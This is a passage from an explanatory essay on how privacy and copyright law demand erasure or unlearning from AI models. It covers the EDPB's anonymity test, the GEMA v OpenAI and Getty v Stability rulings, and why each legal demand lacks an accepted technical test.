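This standard is closer to resistance to recovery than to retrain equivalence, and it depends on who can access the model. Regulators may demand tougher tests for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB adds that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. A developer who can't document effective measures may be in breach for that reason alone.

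Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper of July 2024, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because its weights record only relationships between fragments of words. People could then demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but would have no claim concerning the weights. This view is hard to reconcile with models that can recite parts of their training data. Still, the EDPB's opinion guides regulators and isn't a court ruling. Enforcement hasn't settled much either. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues report that a court later overturned the decision.

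### When the model itself has to go

A regulator that finds a developer trained on personal data unlawfully can impose a fine, suspend the processing or order the developer to erase the data. If erasing part of the dataset isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB lists technical and financial feasibility among the considerations, and retraining as a possible remedy. It mentions unlearning only as an optional safeguard, and groups together techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data without distinguishing between the two.

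The difference matters for a developer who trained a model unlawfully and then made it anonymous. In the EDPB's view, if running the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect it. The developer could then keep every general skill the model had learned from the data.

Some US orders deny companies the benefit of personal data by requiring them to delete models or algorithms developed with it, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. In a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children. Deleting a whole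 model removes the capabilities derived from the data without any test of what the weights contain, but it also removes everything else the model can do. Neither case involved a large language model, whose deletion would be a far greater loss to other users.

### Whether memorised text is a copy

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Munich's regional court ruled largely in GEMA's favour (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that the models themselves therefore contained copies.

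Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for the words of each song, without web search, and received altered but recognisable versions. The judges considered the lyrics too long and complex for the resemblance to be chance. OpenAI argued that users can provoke such answers and demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 small word tasks whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. But the riddle gave clues to nearly every word, whereas GEMA's questions included little more than the title.

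EU copyright law covers copies made by any means and in any form. The judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but is still a copy, and to a type of image file that scatters its information. They therefore considered it enough that the model could produce text that recognisably repeated the lyrics, and saw no need to locate a separate record of each song. A German exception for text and data mining covered the copies made to assemble the training data, but not the memorised ones.

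The court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models or in the chatbot's answers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI might comply with the prohibition on answers by using an output filter, but that wouldn't satisfy the one on models. The ruling isn't final, and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary, lists it as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges mentioned C-250/25, a Hungarian case then before the EU's highest court that raises related questions.

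A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). The case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. In a passage reproduced by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the judge wrote that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and don't store one. She described them as the product of patterns and features learned in training.

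The two cases rested on different arguments, however. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never claimed that the model stored its pictures. It argued that importing the model into Britain was unlawful because making it there would have infringed copyright. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because it couldn't show that any training took place in Britain. Getty said it dropped its claim about the images the model produced because Stability had agreed to block the relevant prompts. Blocking prompts is a form of suppression, and it left open whether the model had memorised any picture. The London ruling is therefore weak evidence against treating memorised text as a copy.

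Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

If the Munich ruling stands, unlearning could become a way to comply with it, but the kind of evidence the court used can't show that unlearning worked. Lyrics in a model's output prove that the model can reproduce them, but their absence may mean only that fine-tuning has suppressed them. The court didn't have to decide whether a model still contains a copy of suppressed lyrics if a little further training would bring them back.

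### Two different remedies

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing training data and suppressing outputs are different remedies, and that neither guarantees what policymakers usually want. Suppression can't satisfy a law that requires removal, and a model retrained without the data may still produce something similar. Neither remedy controls what people do with an output that looks harmless.

CommonCanvas, an image generator, shows how removing training data can fail. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it resembles a model retrained without Disney's own pictures. But it can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because he appears in personal photographs that people had shared under these licences. Removing those photographs would also remove lawful material, and a filter that recognises Mickey Mouse has to contain information about what he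 looks like.

Copyright law adds a difficulty that algorithms are unlikely to resolve, because US courts decide case by case whether works are "substantially similar". A parody may be lawful where a close imitation isn't, and an unlearning method can't determine whether someone will use a picture of Spider-Man for a parody or to replace the original.

A developer might also defend itself by retraining a model without an artist's work and arguing that, if the model still produces much the same picture, the work didn't cause the resemblance. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because other copies of the work may remain in the data. A different picture wouldn't reliably show copying either, since two models trained on the same data can produce different pictures. Retraining several models would help account for this random variation, but not for undiscovered copies of the work.

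### A request that the news outlives

Suppose Daniel wrote about his bankruptcy on his blog, and three local newspapers reported it. A developer trained a chatbot on the blog and the articles. Daniel now asks the developer to erase his data, but the articles stay in the training data.

Testers ask the chatbot about Daniel's finances many times. The original model mentions the bankruptcy in 90% of its answers. A model retrained without the blog does so in 85%, because the articles contain the same fact, and one retrained without the blog or the articles does so in 5%, by guessing. The correct result depends on what Daniel is entitled to:

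| Daniel's entitlement | What the developer must do | Correct disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure of the blog | Remove the blog's influence | About 85% |
| Erasure of everything about the bankruptcy | Remove the influence of the blog and the articles | About 5% |
| An end to disclosure | Suppress the answer | 0% |

If Daniel's complaint is that he never agreed to the use of his blog, removing it may be enough. Bogen and colleagues think that later inferences about a person may then be acceptable, if they come from data the developer may lawfully use. But even if the developer erased the blog perfectly, a model that still mentions the bankruptcy 85% of the time would fail the EDPB's test of anonymity, and so would still contain Daniel's personal data.

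The articles also contain personal data about him, so his request may extend to them. The exception for freedom of expression most clearly protects the newspapers' own publication, and it is less certain how far it protects a developer who trains on their articles. If the articles must be removed, someone has to find them all and decide what to do with one that lists twenty bankruptcies. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem for family photographs and pictures in which a person appears only in the background.

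Stopping disclosure is closest to what search engines do. In a 2019 case, the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain results from the European versions of its search engine, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. A chatbot could likewise stop disclosing Daniel's bankruptcy, but the developer would then have to keep his name, and perhaps the bankruptcy itself, in a filter designed to protect him.

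### Beyond the weights

Even if the developer removes every trace of the bankruptcy from the weights, the chatbot may retrieve it from elsewhere. Many chatbots search stored documents, and some work as agents that take notes and use them in later tasks. Xu and colleagues' survey describes such a system as a network of components linked by the routes information can take. One of Daniel's articles might enter a search index, then an agent's summary, then a saved answer, and finally the training data for the next model. Deleting the article leaves the later copies in place, and the information could return to the index from any of them.

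A request therefore has to cover whatever contains the information, whatever the system derived from it, and whatever could restore it. Let V be the influence that remains along a route p, under access conditions a, at a time h after the deletion. Let Q be the system's general performance and D the change in things that should have stayed the same. Xu and colleagues count the deletion as successful only if, for every p, a and h,

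V(p, a, h) ≤ ε_p, Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ

where the evaluators choose the limits ε_p, η and κ beforehand. They must also check that the developer has deleted the source and invalidated its copies. With six routes, three kinds of access and four dates, V alone needs 72 measurements. If evaluators complete 71 and find nothing, the claim is still unsupported, because the missing one might have revealed a leak.

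Some copies are outside the developer's control. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell the recipients of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. However, a recipient's reply doesn't prove that it deleted its copy, and a developer who has published a model's weights may not know who has them.

Erasing data from one model doesn't keep it out of later models, which may train on an old copy of the dataset or on the earlier model's answers. The EDPB expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check whether that developer used personal data unlawfully, in more detail where the risks are greater. That check may not reveal an erasure request that the developer overlooked.

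### When requests keep coming

Privacy laws also set deadlines. Bogen and colleagues cite California's law, which gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. Retraining for each request is out of the question, but a developer could collect requests and deal with them together. If a new training run starts every s days and takes d days, a request that arrives just after one run has started waits almost

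s + d

days for a model that takes it into account. With a 60-day run and a 90-day limit, the developer would have to start a new run every 30 days and always have two in progress. Dividing the data into shards, as SISA does, would reduce the work.

Updating the existing model is much faster, but the damage can build up. In the experiments that introduced the MUSE benchmark in 2024, Weijia Shi and colleagues found that existing methods often harmed general performance and couldn't sustain a series of requests. This is a serious weakness for privacy, where requests never stop. Google removed more than 170,000 links within months of the 2014 ruling. If each of that many deletions cost a model just 0.001% of its remaining performance, it would be left with

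0.99999^170,000 ≈ 18%

of what it started with. Real losses may not multiply so neatly, and processing requests in batches would reduce the number of updates. But a test with a single request can't detect such small losses. It also can't show whether a later update brings back something the model had forgotten earlier.

Guo and colleagues' method for linear classifiers keeps a bound on its own error, so a developer can tell when to retrain. Nobody has a comparable bound for the usual updates to a large language model, so a developer can't calculate when to stop updating and retrain.

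### Legal demands as testable claims

Each legal demand implies a claim that researchers could try to test. In most cases, regulators and courts have not accepted any test as sufficient:

| Legal demand | Testable claim | Accepted test |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a person's records | The stored training data no longer contains any of an agreed list of records | Searching works for listed records; **none** for finding every record about a person |
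| Remove the records' influence, if Article 17 covers weights | The model differs from retrained models no more than they differ from one another | **None** for a large model that nobody can afford to retrain |
| Make the model anonymous | The chance of obtaining anyone's data by reasonably likely means is below a stated limit | **None**: the EDPB gives no number for "insignificant" |
| Stop disclosing a fact | The deployed system reveals it in fewer than a stated share of attempts | Researchers can measure this; **none** has an agreed limit |
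| Keep no copy of a work in the weights | Nobody can recover recognisable passages from the model | The Munich court accepted simple questions as proof of a copy; **none** for its absence |
| Delete an unlawfully trained model | No copy or derived model remains | **None** from the outside; records and inspections can support the claim |
| Erase data across a whole system | The information doesn't return by any route, now or later | **None** |

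An audit of the developer's process may be more convincing evidence of deletion from the weights than any test of the resulting model. But neither an audit nor a retrained model can establish anonymity, as Daniel's case shows.

The EDPB's requirement also has to hold for every person, so an average is not enough. If testers ask a model for a fact about someone 3,000 times and it never reveals it, they can be about 95% confident that the disclosure rate for those questions is below one in 1,000. Testing a million people this way would take three billion attempts, and a new kind of question could still extract the fact. Regulators will therefore have to accept tests on a sample, probably weighted towards the people most at risk, such as those whose data appears often in the training set.

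Researchers could help regulators by building a test chatbot with a search index, an agent's memory and several successive models, all built from text about invented people. Some facts would appear only in a person's own posts, and others in news reports too. The researchers would process thousands of erasure requests in sequence and, after each batch, measure disclosure, general performance and the return of deleted facts. Several regulators would then judge the same results independently. If they disagreed about which requests the developer had fulfilled, the law would need a clearer standard before any benchmark could test compliance with it.
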